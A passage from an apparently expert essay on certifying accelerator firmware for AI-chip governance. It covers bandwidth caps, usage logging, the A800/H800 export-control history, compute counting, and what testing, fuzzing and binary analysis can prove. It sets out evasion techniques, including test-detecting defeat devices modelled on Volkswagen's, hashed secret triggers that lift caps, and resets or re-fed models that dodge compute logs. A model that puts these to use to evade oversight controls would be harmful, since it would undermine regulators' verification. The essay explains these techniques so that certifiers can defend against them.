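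The list should also name unused links. According to Dell's *PowerEdge* support note, the H100 chip has 18 NVLink connections, but one version of the card, the H100 NVL, runs only 12 and keeps the rest on standby. A specification limited to "the 12 active links" would not cover traffic on a standby link that somebody later activated.

With these choices made, the rule might look like this:

> In every window of length t between power-on and power-off, under every setting that an operator can select, the 18 NVLink connections and the PCIe interface together carry at most 400 GB/s × t + 10 MB of payload, counting both directions.

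The 10 MB allowance lets the chip run all its links at full speed for about 16 microseconds. Other choices would be reasonable, but with the rule this specific, a single good measurement could show that a chip breaks it.

### Defining "usage logging active"

A chip whose log is switched on but empty has logging "active" in some sense. The word can stand for any of four claims:

- Completeness: every job produces a record.
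- Accuracy: each record is correct.
- Integrity: nobody can alter or drop a record.
- Response: if the log goes missing, somebody notices or the chip stops.

Whether a log is complete depends on what counts as a job. A regulator might count a three-month training run as one job, but the GPU runs it as many kernels, small programs that each perform one step of a calculation. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that an accelerator might process 10 kernels per second and that a description of each would take about a kilobyte. That comes to 864 MB per chip per day, or 10 GB per second for a cluster of a million chips. The actual rate is probably higher, since many kernels finish in well under a millisecond. A chip that recorded only its total operations once an hour would produce less than a megabyte a year, but the log couldn't show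 whether the operations belonged to one large training run or to thousands of small jobs.

The specification must state how accurate a count of the chip's operations has to be. Petrie and Aarne list several ways to count them, including hardware counters, scanning each kernel's code, and estimating from power use. A tolerance of 1 percent might suit the counters but would probably rule out the power estimate. The specification must also define an operation, since multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes much less hardware than multiplying two 64-bit numbers.

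The chip can sign and number its records to protect the log's integrity, but an operator could still delete the latest 50 records without leaving a gap in the numbering. The chip therefore has to report its newest number regularly so that a verifier can tell when records are missing.

The response claim is the easiest to forget, but without it a chip could keep a perfect log that nobody ever collects. If a chip sends nothing, it may be idle, broken or unplugged, or someone may be hiding its activity. A specification can therefore require a signed log entry every hour, even when the chip has done no work, and require the chip to stop if nobody acknowledges its log for, say, seven days. Petrie and Aarne describe a similar scheme, in which an accelerator needs a new licence from time to time to keep running. They point out that if this time is measured in processor cycles instead of with a secure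 clock, an operator could leave the chip unused to save up operating time for later.

A complete specification says what the firmware must do when the chip's log memory fills up because nobody has collected the records. The firmware has three simple options. It can overwrite the oldest records, which breaks the log's integrity. It can stop recording, which breaks completeness. Or it can stop accepting jobs, which preserves both but could let a network failure halt an expensive cluster. Engineers tend to avoid the third option because customers hate it, so if the specification doesn't mention full buffers, the firmware will probably do one of the other two.

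The other event is a reset. If the chip keeps its newest records in ordinary memory and saves them every ten seconds, a reset can destroy up to ten seconds of history. An operator who knew this could reset the chip just before each save. Each reset interrupts the work, so this would be a clumsy way to train a model, but it might hide short jobs. The firmware could prevent this by saving a "job started" record before each job begins. Counting resets in permanent memory would at least let a verifier see that a chip had restarted, say, 4,000 times in a day.

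### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists divide properties like these into safety and liveness properties. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, so one bad run refutes it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. No finite run can refute it, because the good thing might still happen later.

The bandwidth cap as defined above is a safety property, meaning that a single recorded window with too many bytes shows that the chip has broken the rule, whatever it does afterwards. If the rule had no window and said only that "the chip's long-run average is at most 400 GB/s", an inspector who watched the chip run at 900 GB/s for a month couldn't show a violation, because two quiet months could still bring the average below the limit.

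Accuracy and integrity are also safety properties, since one false or altered record violates them. Whether completeness and response are safety or liveness properties depends on their wording. "Every job eventually produces a record" is a liveness property, while "every job produces a record within one second of finishing" is a safety property. Likewise, "somebody notices a missing log" becomes a safety property once it has a deadline.

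A test can catch a violation of a safety property, but passing any number of tests doesn't prove that the property always holds. A test can't catch a violation of a liveness property, because every test ends after a finite time. If a tester waits an hour for a record that doesn't arrive, the firmware may be broken or just slow.

Safety and liveness properties also need different kinds of proof. The usual way to prove a safety property is to find an invariant, a condition that holds in every state the program can reach. For the token bucket, the invariant might be that the number of tokens never falls below zero. A liveness proof must show that each step brings the program closer to the promised event, and it usually depends on assumptions such as "the processor keeps running this task" and "the power stays on". An operator who wants to hide something can violate the second assumption by cutting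 the power.

Writers of governance rules should therefore attach a deadline to every "eventually". This requires the chip or the verifier to have a clock that the operator can't adjust.

A chip can satisfy safety properties by doing nothing. A chip that is switched off never exceeds a bandwidth cap, and an empty log contains no false records. A completeness claim is therefore needed to keep an empty log from passing as a good one. Buyers will also want some assurance that a capped chip reliably delivers its 400 GB/s, but that is a commercial requirement that doesn't concern the regulator.

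### Did the A800 and H800 caps serve their purpose?

A precise rule can still be the wrong rule. The best evidence comes from US export controls, which used interconnect speed as a criterion for a year.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to send certain chips to China. It applied to chips that "have or are programmable to have" a total transfer rate of 600 GB/s or more, in both directions together, over all inputs and outputs except those to volatile memory. The chips also had to have a computing score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with 600 GB/s of NVLink and a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992.

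This rule specifies the direction of transfer, counts PCIe as well as NVLink, and covers speed that somebody could unlock after the sale. It has no measurement window or burst allowance, and needs neither, because it defines the rate as the highest value that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. An official could therefore apply it without testing a chip.

Nvidia responded with versions that had slower links. The A800 replaced the A100 in China, with a chip-to-chip rate of 400 GB/s instead of 600, according to Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022). Lenovo's product guide lists the H800, which replaced the H100, with 400 GB/s of NVLink and 128 GB/s of PCIe. The rule's method gives a total of 528 GB/s, below the 600 GB/s threshold. The H800's computing score was roughly two and a half times the computing threshold, so only the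 slower links kept it exportable.

The public record doesn't settle whether the limit is in fuses or in firmware. An Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the government's limit, and AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban* reports that the company attributed this to the hardware. According to a guide by FiberMall, a seller of networking equipment, the A800 has 8 NVLink connections instead of 12, which fits its total of 400 GB/s at 50 GB/s per link. Either fuses that permanently disable four links or firmware that leaves them off could produce this. Nvidia declined to say exactly how the H800 differs from the H100, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800*. The article's figure of around 300 GB/s for the H800 turned out to be wrong.

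Before writing a certificate, a certifier would have to establish whether fuses or firmware enforce the cap. If fuses disable the links, the firmware hash is almost irrelevant to the cap, and the certificate has to cover the fuses. If firmware disables them, the word "programmable" is hard to interpret. Customers can't sign new firmware, but Nvidia can, so only Nvidia can program the chip to run at full speed. The rule doesn't specify whose ability counts.

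There seems to be no public report of anyone restoring an A800 or H800 to full speed, so the caps probably did what Nvidia claimed. The caps did not stop Chinese companies from training advanced models. DeepSeek, for example, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) explains how the company coped with the slower NVLink. It put eight network cards in each eight-GPU server, each rated at 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second, to carry more traffic between servers. During training it also avoided tensor parallelism, which splits each calculation across several GPUs and needs very fast links.

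This is strong evidence that a 400 GB/s cap doesn't prevent large-scale training. It is weaker evidence about how much the cap hindered it. DeepSeek's engineers had to spend time on workarounds, and nobody has published a comparison with the same run on H100s.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) dropped the criterion in October 2023, citing public comments, recent technological developments and its own analysis of the earlier rule's effect on national security. According to Export Compliance Daily, officials expected a new threshold based on "performance density" to capture both the A800 and the H800. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* argues that the agency had overestimated how much of a chokepoint interconnect speed was, and that manufacturers could understate the speed or sell chips with "configurable" speeds that buyers could change later. The second criticism seems a little unfair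 to the 2022 text, since "programmable to have" was presumably meant to cover configurable chips. But the agency had no technical way to find out whether a chip was secretly configurable, and a certificate for firmware and fuses could have helped with that.

Interconnect speed later became a concern again. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly developing new AI chip for China that meets export controls*, the US government targeted the memory and interconnect bandwidth of the H20, another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market.

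A cap that separated training from other uses would have to be far lower and apply to different links. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate the traffic between servers for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. In training, each server has to send and receive about 1.3 terabytes of updates per step, which is on the order of 100 GB/s with a step every 10 seconds. When the same model only answers users' questions, a server with 72 GPUs needs to exchange about 1.4 MB/s, roughly 100,000 times less. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest a limit of about 1 MB/s between servers.

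Even this limit needs exceptions. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's experiment, loading the model onto the GPUs at the start exceeded it. At 1 MB/s, a 671 GB model would take nearly eight days to load, so the specification would have to permit loading while preventing an operator from disguising training traffic as a model. The limit's effectiveness also depends on current training methods. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried DiLoCo, a method in which groups of chips train separately and combine their results only occasionally, here every 500 steps. It reduced the traffic between the servers from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 GB. They conclude that the limit withstands this attempt. At 1 MB/s, 100 GB would still take about 28 hours to send, compared with nearly four months for 10 terabytes. However, their models and cluster were small, and a better method could reduce the traffic further.

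### Counting operations across many chips

Bandwidth is a proxy for the amount of computation that went into a model, which is what regulators mostly want to limit or record. They would like to certify something like "no model leaves this cluster with more than 10²⁶ operations behind it". Petrie and Aarne work out what a device would have to do to check this. Their design, which nobody has built, adds a small, auditable "guarantee processor" to each accelerator. It sits on the path between the accelerator and everything else, so it can inspect, delay or block all data going in and out.

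The method has four steps.

1. The operator turns each accelerator off and on again, to erase any data left over from earlier work.
2. The guarantee processor creates a new random identifier for the session and sets that session's count of operations to zero.
3. Whenever the accelerator sends data to another accelerator, the guarantee processor attaches its whole log, which lists every session it knows of and the count for each.
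4. The receiving processor adds any sessions that are new to it. For those it already has, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

The log keeps a separate count for each session to avoid counting the same work twice. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. With a single running total, B reports 3,000, and A adds this to its own 2,000 to get 5,000. With separate counts, A's log records "A: 2,000, B: 1,000", which adds up to the correct total, 3,000.

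Data from outside the cluster is harder to check, because a developer could train a model up to the limit, save it, and feed it back in as "training data" for a new session whose count starts at zero. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could inspect the outside data and certify its hash, or that the guarantee processor could accept only data whose hash an auditor or a public blockchain had recorded some months earlier. They calculate that with a three-month delay and a limit of 10²⁶ operations per session, reaching 10²⁷ would take at least 30 months. The processor could accept small amounts of unexplained data without these checks, but it would have to keep a tally to make sure the total stayed small.

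Timing creates another loophole, because an accelerator may start sending a long result before it has finished computing it, and the count attached at the start would then be too low. Petrie and Aarne propose adding a margin to the count in advance and cutting off the transmission if the accelerator exceeds that margin. The error doesn't accumulate, because the receiver takes the higher of the two counts instead of adding them.

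Petrie and Aarne estimate that the log for a million accelerators would be about 30 MB, which they consider small beside the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange. This may be optimistic, because Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe individual training messages as megabytes in size, so a full log attached to each one could be larger than the message. However, Petrie and Aarne suggest that some processors could summarise the counts of a whole group, which would shrink the log.

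The bandwidth cap needed three numbers and a list of links. A specification for this property therefore has to define more: an operation, a session, outside data, an acceptable explanation, a long enough delay, a small amount and a safe margin. It also has to define which work counts as contributing to a model. The method can overcount, because it includes all the computation that could have influenced the data, even if it made no difference to the result. It can also undercount, because it may miss work on messages that an accelerator never sends, as Petrie and Aarne acknowledge. If a thousand accelerators each try to write a useful training example and only ten send one on, the log includes only the work of those ten. Whoever writes the rule has to decide whether the other 990 should count.

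## What can be learned without the source code?

Once "bandwidth cap enforced" has a precise meaning, a certifier who has only a chip and its firmware image, as a customer could, can check the firmware in two ways. The certifier can test the chip by running it and measuring what it does, or analyze the binary to work out what its instructions do. Unlike testing, binary analysis can rule out some violations, but researchers have so far managed this only for small pieces of code.

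### Measuring from outside the chip

A simple test of the 400 GB/s cap, which counts both directions, sends 2,000 GB each way between two GPUs at the same time and times the exchange with a clock that neither chip controls. This takes at least about 10 seconds under the cap, but an uncapped H100 could finish in about 4.4 seconds. The tester should send random data, so that nothing along the way can compress it, and check that it arrives intact.

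The tester shouldn't rely on the chip's own traffic counters, since a vendor that hid a way to lift the cap could also make the counters report 400 GB/s.

The tester needs a probe on the wires to catch short bursts that a ten-second average hides. Test-equipment makers sell analysers that record PCIe traffic packet by packet. NVLink is Nvidia's own design, so a tester would probably need Nvidia's help to decode it, which is awkward when Nvidia is the company being examined.

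To check usage logging, the tester gives the chip a job of known size. Multiplying two 10,000 by 10,000 matrices takes about 2 trillion operations, so after 500 such multiplications the log should show about 10¹⁵ operations.

Stress tests repeat these measurements in harsher conditions, for example with every link busy, the chip hot, or the power failing halfway through a transfer. They are good at exposing honest mistakes. Suppose a programmer stored the byte count in a 32-bit counter, which resets to zero after 4.3 GB. A stress test running at 400 GB/s would reach that limit and reveal the bug in about 11 milliseconds, while a test that moved only 1 GB would miss it.

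### Fuzzing

Fuzzing means feeding a program many generated inputs and watching for misbehaviour. For a bandwidth cap, the obvious inputs are the driver's commands to GSP-RM, of which Gu and colleagues decoded 1,588 types. Trying every ordered pair of types takes about 2.5 million tests, or 29 days at one test per second. Trying every sequence of three would take about 127 years at that rate, even without varying the values the commands carry, so a fuzzer has to choose its inputs well.

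The usual method is coverage-guided fuzzing, which *BullsEye* (Ralli and Coppa, 2026) explains in detail. The fuzzer keeps a queue of inputs. It picks one, changes a few bytes and runs the program. If the changed input causes a jump between two pieces of code that no earlier input caused, the fuzzer adds it to the queue and later changes it further. The fuzzer gradually reaches deeper parts of the program this way.

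Random changes to an input almost never pass a check for a specific four-byte value. Modern fuzzers get around this by recording both sides of each comparison as the program runs. If the program compares part of the input with a constant, the fuzzer replaces that part with the constant and tries again.

All this requires seeing which code runs, and a tester usually can't see that on a real chip, so researchers run the firmware in an emulator, a program that imitates the device's processor. Ralli and Coppa did this with closed, Linux-based firmware from devices such as routers and cameras, steering the fuzzer toward known flaws. Their tool reproduced all 40 known flaws in 32 firmware images, while the best of four other fuzzers reproduced 35. This is good evidence that fuzzing works on closed firmware when the tester has an emulator and a target. An accelerator's firmware is harder to emulate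 because it constantly reads and writes specialised hardware that no public emulator seems to model, and a certifier has no known flaw to aim at.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a tester runs 10,000 independent tests and the chip never exceeds the cap. If each test has the same probability p of a violation, the chance of 10,000 clean tests is (1 − p)^10,000. That chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.03 percent, so the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of clean tests gives a good approximation of this 95 percent limit.

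Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about 3 million runs without a failure. At ten seconds each, that is nearly a year on one chip, or a little over eight hours on 1,000 chips. Such testing is practical and gives useful assurance against accidental failures.

The bound applies only to the conditions that the tester sampled. Suppose someone deliberately programmed the firmware to lift the cap when it receives one particular 32-bit number. There are about 4.3 billion 32-bit numbers, so a million random inputs have about a 0.02 percent chance of including the right one. The tester will almost certainly see no failures in a million runs and conclude that the failure rate is below 3 in a million. That is correct for random inputs, where the rate is 1 in 4.3 billion, but an operator who knows the number can send it and get full speed every time.

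A tester could try all 4.3 billion values of a 32-bit trigger in 72 minutes at a million per second, but a 64-bit trigger would take more than 580,000 years. A fuzzer that records comparisons could find a plain 64-bit trigger quickly if it could watch the code run. The vendor can prevent this by having the firmware hash the input and compare the hash with a stored value. Copying the stored hash into the input would not work, because the fuzzer needs the number that produces the hash.

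### How Volkswagen's engine firmware passed its tests

On 18 September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of evading its emissions tests. The engine software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected when a test was under way and ran the engine cleanly until it ended. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Without the source code, Contag, Li and colleagues worked out how the software did this (*How They Did It*, 2017).

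Regulators test a car in a laboratory, on rollers that let the wheels turn while the car stays in place. The driver follows a published speed profile, which in the main American test lasts 1,877 seconds and covers about 11 miles. Publishing the profile lets anyone repeat the test, but it also lets a manufacturer write software that detects the test.

The software ran on an engine control unit made by Bosch, a parts supplier. Bosch wrote the code, and each carmaker then set thousands of constants to suit its cars. The test detection had the innocent name "acoustic condition", and it worked roughly like this:

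1. When the engine starts, the condition switches on if the temperatures and air pressure lie within wide ranges that almost any start satisfies. While the condition is on, the car runs in its clean mode.
2. The firmware tracks the time and the distance travelled, and compares them with several pairs of curves. Each pair forms a corridor around the distance that a car would have covered at each moment of an official test.
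3. Once the car has strayed outside every corridor at least once, the condition switches off and stays off for the rest of the trip. A few other events, such as too many engine revolutions, also switch it off.
4. Code elsewhere in the firmware reads the condition and chooses between two sets of constants, for example for fuel injection or for how much exhaust the engine recirculates.

The firmware treats every trip as a test until the driving pattern shows that it isn't one. A mistake therefore only keeps emissions low for longer than necessary on an ordinary trip, and the car still passes the official test.

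The detection grew more elaborate. The earliest versions had no curves, versions from 2007 had five pairs, and later ones had ten. Four firmware images from December 2014, when California's regulator was already investigating Volkswagen, also checked the steering wheel, which a driver doesn't need to turn during a test on rollers.

Contag and colleagues had a lot of help from documentation. Bosch describes each firmware release in "function sheets", with block diagrams of every function and the names of its variables. One is more than 8,700 pages long. Bosch doesn't publish these, but car-tuning enthusiasts trade them online, along with files that match variable names to memory addresses. The team couldn't be certain the documents were authentic, so they checked the key parts against the code.

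Once the researchers understood the mechanism, they built a tool called CurveDiff to look for it in other firmware. CurveDiff examines the code without running it, because the team had no easy way to emulate the engine unit. It finds the standard routine that reads a value off a curve, then looks for pairs of calls that use the same time but different curves. The firmware must also compare both results with the same distance. CurveDiff then extracts the curves and checks whether any official test fits between them.

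The team ran CurveDiff on 963 firmware images. It analysed 924 successfully, timed out on 20 and failed on 19. (The paper's introduction says 926 were analysed, but only 924 matches the other counts.) CurveDiff found a potential defeat device in 406 of the 924 images, or 44 percent, and took less than two minutes per image on average. At least one pair of curves was active in 333 of the 406. In the other 73, the curves held values that no trip could match, which disabled the check.

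Finding the detection code doesn't establish what that code affects. For exhaust recirculation, the team confirmed a link to the acoustic condition in at least 268 images. In 247 of these, the condition changed the constants that the engine used.

The team also found a different device in the Fiat 500X. The car's firmware had separate logic for "homologation" (official approval) and "real driving". The homologation logic could start a cleaning cycle for the nitrogen-oxide trap only in the first 1,600 seconds (nearly 27 minutes) after the engine started, which is about as long as a standard test. CurveDiff can't find a timer like this because it looks only for curves, so the team found it by reading the Fiat's function sheet and firmware.

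### What carries over to chips

Firmware could recognise a bandwidth test as easily as Volkswagen's software recognised an emissions test. A bandwidth test usually starts soon after the chip boots, involves a handful of GPUs, and runs a well-known benchmark for a few minutes. Firmware could pass any such test by enforcing the cap only for the first 100 hours after startup, or only when fewer than 64 GPUs are connected. No public evidence shows that an accelerator vendor has done this, but a vendor that wanted to sell fast chips under an export licence for slow ones would have a motive similar to Volkswagen's.

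The 73 images with disabled curves are also a warning for certifiers, because they contained the detection code and only the constants made it harmless. In these cars, the constants were in the firmware image, where an analyst could read them. On an accelerator, the equivalent values may be in fuses or stored settings outside the image.

The analysis itself would be much harder to repeat. Nvidia publishes no equivalent of the function sheets for GSP-RM, and an official certifier could hardly base a public finding on leaked files of uncertain origin. Contag and colleagues could also check whether a pair of curves matched an official test, because those tests are public. A certifier who has to show that a chip contains no bypass has no such pattern to search for. CurveDiff found nothing in 518 of the images it analysed, but this doesn't show that they were clean, since it would also have missed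 the defeat device in the Fiat.

Black-box testers can make a test harder to recognise by varying it. Hermanns, Biewer and colleagues (2018), in *Verification, Testing, and Runtime Monitoring of Automotive Exhaust Emissions*, ran a Nissan on rollers through the old European test, but made its speed rise and fall by 5 km/h around the prescribed speed. The car's speed stayed within 14 km/h of its speed in their standard run, but it emitted 3.24 times as much nitrogen oxide. They argue that a small change in input shouldn't cause such a large change in output, and treat the jump as a sign of hidden logic. It isn't proof, because badly designed software could also react sharply.

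A chip tester could run real training jobs instead of benchmarks and vary the number of GPUs, the length of the run and the pattern of traffic. This could expose firmware that follows the rule only when a workload looks like a test. It wouldn't expose a secret 64-bit command, because no ordinary workload would include it.

Hermanns and colleagues also measured emissions on ordinary roads, using about $100 of equipment and the car's own exhaust sensor. An Audi A7 emitted 68 mg of nitrogen oxides per kilometre with a full tank of exhaust-cleaning fluid and 187 mg with a nearly empty one. They chose to vary the fluid level because they already knew that this model used less fluid when it ran low. Inspectors could do the equivalent for chips by measuring link traffic in working data centres at unannounced times. This would detect firmware that complies with the rule only in the laboratory, but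 the operator would have to let the inspectors in, and an operator who knows how to lift the cap could restore it before they arrive.

### Taking the binary apart

Binary analysis starts with disassembly, which turns the numbers in a firmware image back into instructions. *Trustworthy Verification of RISC-V Binaries Using Symbolic Execution in HolBA* (Palmskog, Lindner and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example for RISC-V, the family of processor designs that Nvidia uses for its control processors. A function that adds one to a number becomes two instructions. The first is stored as 00150513, which a disassembler translates as "addi a0,a0,1", meaning "add 1 to register a0". The second returns to the code that called the function. A vendor's release image normally leaves out the programmer's comments and most of the names, so the analyst has to infer each function's purpose from what it does.

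The analyst then works out which instructions can follow which, a step called control-flow recovery. Most jumps contain their destination, but an indirect jump goes to an address that the program calculates as it runs. Suppose GSP-RM handles each command by looking up the address of the right routine in a table. The jump instruction then contains only something like "go to the address in register a5". If the analyst misses one of the possible addresses, they could overlook the routine that lifts the cap.

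Symbolic execution explores many inputs at once by running the code with symbols in place of numbers. If the code checks whether a command x equals 3,735,928,559, the tool follows both branches and records that x must equal that number in the first and must not in the second. If the first branch writes 18 to the register that sets the number of active links, the tool has found both the bypass and the number that triggers it. A million random tests would have had about a 0.02 percent chance of finding that number.

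The number of paths through the firmware can double at every branch. Thirty independent branches give more than a billion paths, and a loop adds more on every pass. Tools therefore set time limits, merge similar paths or analyse one function at a time, but each of these can make the analysis less precise or leave some behaviour unexplored.

Even a perfect account of the firmware's instructions doesn't explain what they do to the hardware. Nvidia doesn't document most of its registers publicly, so an analyst may see hundreds of writes to unexplained addresses. An analyst who can change values on a real chip and measure what happens can identify some of these registers, but such experiments can't easily show that no other register affects link speed.

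A vendor can also encrypt the firmware image so that an analyst can't disassemble it without the key. An analyst can sometimes get around this, because the device needs the key to run its own firmware. Bishop Fox, a security firm, reported in 2026 that an AI model had decrypted a network vendor's firmware image with little human help. A key that never leaves the chip's hardware would be much harder to get.

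### BootKeeper: checking one property of boot firmware

A tool can check a property of a binary if the property is narrow enough. *BootKeeper* (Chevalier, Cristalli and colleagues, 2019) checks that a PC's startup firmware measures itself accurately, which attestation relies on. The firmware is supposed to hash its own code and send the result to a security chip. Earlier researchers had shown that a 51-byte change to the measuring code could make it send the genuine firmware's hash while a different version ran.

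BootKeeper checks that the firmware uses a genuine hash function, that nothing alters the result on its way to the security chip, and that the measurement covers all the code that can run. It first uses symbolic execution to find the instruction that writes to the security chip. It then traces the written value back to the function that produced it and compares that function's structure with known SHA-1 implementations. Next, it follows the value forward to look for anything that changes it. Finally, it recovers the control flow and checks that all reachable code lies in memory that the firmware hashes.

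The team tested BootKeeper on a small sample of two open-source firmware projects, SeaBIOS and EDK II, and one malicious image that they wrote. They planned to compile each in five ways, for 15 builds in total, but a bug in SeaBIOS prevented one build from compiling. BootKeeper found the write to the security chip in 12 of the remaining 14 builds and missed it in two EDK II builds with little or no optimisation. These results cover only the step of finding that write, not the whole analysis.

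To test the rest, the team built several attacks, including a doctored hash function, unmeasured code, and a genuine measurement that the firmware replaced with a forged one at the last moment. BootKeeper detected all of them, and it analysed a valid image in less than two minutes.

BootKeeper's result is encouraging for a certifier because the tool checked what the code does using only the binary. But it could look for the right write because the security chip's address is in a public standard, and NVLink has no public equivalent. The measuring code is also small and takes no input from users, while GSP-RM is designed to take commands from the driver. Chevalier and colleagues acknowledge that an unresolved indirect jump could hide code from the tool, and that a check against a hash value defeats symbolic execution as it does a fuzzer. They didn't test any vendor's closed firmware.

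### HolBA: proofs about machine code

BootKeeper's users have to trust that BootKeeper itself has no bugs. HolBA, a library for the proof assistant HOL4, removes much of the need for that trust. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. HolBA translates, or "lifts", each machine instruction into a simpler language that makes all its effects explicit, and produces a proof that the translation behaves like the original according to a formal model of the processor. An analyst can then prove a property of the translation and conclude that it also holds for the binary.

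Lifting works on fairly large programs. *TrABin* (Lindner, Guanciale and Metere, 2019) reports lifting the SQLite database, with 61,134 instructions, in about 11 hours. For the text editor vim, with 490,398 instructions, translating the individual instructions took 40 hours, but combining the results into one theorem did not finish in the time allowed. The platform took about 33,000 lines of HOL4 code to build.

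Proving properties of the lifted code is much harder. The 2019 version could do this automatically only for code without loops. The team limited most of the fragments to 150 blocks (a block is roughly one instruction) but handled a few larger ones from an encryption routine. They checked only that the code never reaches an error such as a misaligned memory access.

Palmskog and colleagues used the more capable 2025 version to prove that the body of the main loop in an 847-instruction binary of the ChaCha20 cipher computes what a mathematical description of the cipher requires. They didn't prove that the cipher is secure or verify the whole program. They also verified two routines, totaling 81 instructions, that save and restore a program's state when a small operating-system kernel interrupts it. Lifting the code and executing it symbolically took a few minutes for the cipher and less than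 a minute for the kernel routines.

People still had to write the specifications and translate them by hand into HolBA's language, and the kernel's author checked the kernel's specifications by reading them. The proofs also rely on the processor model and on an external solver, whose answers HOL4 doesn't check. Running time grows quickly with program size. Symbolically executing the first round of another cipher, AES, took 5.5 seconds for a 264-instruction version and 68 seconds for a 637-instruction version.

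The rough estimate for GSP-RM was 850,000 instructions for one chip, about a thousand times as many as in the ChaCha20 binary. A proof about the whole program is therefore far beyond anything these teams have published, but a proof about a few hundred instructions of enforcement logic looks feasible. It would be useful only if the certifier could also show that the rest of the program can't interfere with that logic, for example because the hardware stops it from writing to the link registers.

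### Why no tool can settle every case

Part of the difficulty is that no tool can correctly determine, for every possible firmware image, whether the firmware ever lifts the cap. If such a tool existed, a vendor could include a copy of it in its firmware and have the firmware run the tool on its own image at startup. The firmware would then lift the cap if and only if the tool predicted that it never would, so the prediction would always be wrong. Alan Turing used a similar argument in 1936, and Rice's theorem later extended it to every non-trivial property of what programs compute.

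Strictly speaking, the argument applies only to computers with unlimited memory. A real chip has a finite number of states, so a tool could in principle check them all. In practice there are far too many to check, because even one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states.

An analyst can still prove a property of a particular program. Suppose a firmware image contains only one instruction that can write to the link register, the hardware prevents any other access, and the instruction always writes the number 8. Then "at most eight links are active" is an invariant, and the proof is short. The theorem rules out only a tool that gives a correct yes or no for every program, so a useful tool can still exist if it is allowed to answer "don't know".

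A certifier can refuse to certify firmware when the analysis is inconclusive. BootKeeper similarly marks an image as invalid if it can't find a recognised hash function. Refusing certification in these cases gives the vendor a reason to write firmware that tools can analyse, with few indirect jumps and a small, separate piece of enforcement logic. It also means rejecting some compliant firmware, and vendors will complain.

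### How much AI narrows the gap

Reading a large binary takes skilled people a long time, and AI models can now do some of this work. In 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model could reverse-engineer closed-source software. According to Penligent, a security vendor, the model first rebuilds plausible source code from the binary, then looks for flaws in the rebuilt code and checks them against the original binary where appropriate.

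Rebuilding source code from a binary is called decompilation, and small errors in the result matter a great deal to a certifier. Traditional decompilers such as Ghidra and Hex-Rays produce ugly code with visible placeholders for anything they couldn't recover, while AI decompilers produce clean code that looks finished. Researchers usually judge the AI output by whether it compiles and passes a set of tests. *Revisiting Re-executability* (2026) points out that agreement on a limited set of tests doesn't establish that two programs always behave the same way.

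*When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (Liu, Raff and Micinski, 2026) compared decompiled code from eight AI systems with the original functions on thousands of generated inputs. Of the decompiled functions that passed every test in the standard benchmarks, 4.9 percent behaved differently from the original on some input. For one system, the figure was 13 percent. In one example, the outputs of two AI systems passed all ten standard tests but matched the original function on only 70 and 66 of 100 new inputs, while those of the conventional decompilers Ghidra and Hex-Rays matched it on all 100. The standard tests had used only small numbers and never reached one branch of the function.

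Liu and colleagues also had AI models tidy up Ghidra's output for functions from real software libraries. The best model raised the share that compiled from 75 to 90 percent but lowered the share that behaved like the original from 74 to 62 percent. When functions contained known security flaws, the flaw was missing from the decompiled version in up to a tenth of cases, so a certifier who read only that version could miss a bypass. The true error rates may be higher, since testing more inputs might reveal more differences. However, most of the systems were specialised decompilers rather than the strongest general models, and some are very small. *CoDe-R* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes the first 1.3-billion-parameter model whose output passes its tests more than half the time on average.

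General models working as agents with disassemblers and debuggers have other weaknesses. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from the Claude and GPT-5 families on 88 reverse-engineering puzzles. On hard puzzles, the agents usually recovered the program's structure but got stuck working out what it did, and more time or effort rarely helped. The puzzles are much smaller than real firmware. Models released since then may do better.

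*ReproBench* (2026) tested AI agents on real firmware from internet-connected devices. The agents gathered information and analysed the firmware well, but scored only 3.7 out of 20 at getting it to run outside its device. A certifier who wanted to fuzz accelerator firmware in an emulator would face the same problem with less common hardware.

Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* also questions the published successes, because nobody outside Anthropic knows how many false alarms the model produced and because such models do best on software that resembles their training data, like popular open-source projects. GSP-RM is unusual software, although Nvidia's open driver code gives a model some clues about GSP-RM's commands.

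False alarms matter less for a bandwidth cap than for many other problems, because a tester can check them. If an AI model is used to find commands that lift the cap, the tester can send those commands to a real chip and measure the links. A model that is wrong 99 times out of 100 would still be useful. But no quick experiment can confirm that no such commands exist, so AI is more useful to a certifier for finding reasons to reject firmware than for justifying its approval.

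That could change if AI models wrote proofs in a system like HOL4. The proof assistant checks every step, so the certifier would have to trust the specification, the processor model and the checker, but not the AI model. Nobody seems to have published such a proof for accelerator firmware. An AI model working from the binary alone would also need to know what the registers do, which has to come from experiments or the vendor.

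## What does source code review establish, and does the source match the chip?

A certifier with the vendor's source code can answer many questions that an analyst with only the binary cannot. The code has names and comments, the vendor's register documentation usually comes with it, and the certifier can ask the engineers what an odd function is for. The certifier can therefore realistically look for every way to lift the bandwidth cap. But the chip runs a binary, so the certifier must also establish that the vendor built that binary from the reviewed source. Britain spent about a decade trying to do this for Huawei's telecoms equipment and only partly succeeded.

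### Tracing every way around the rule

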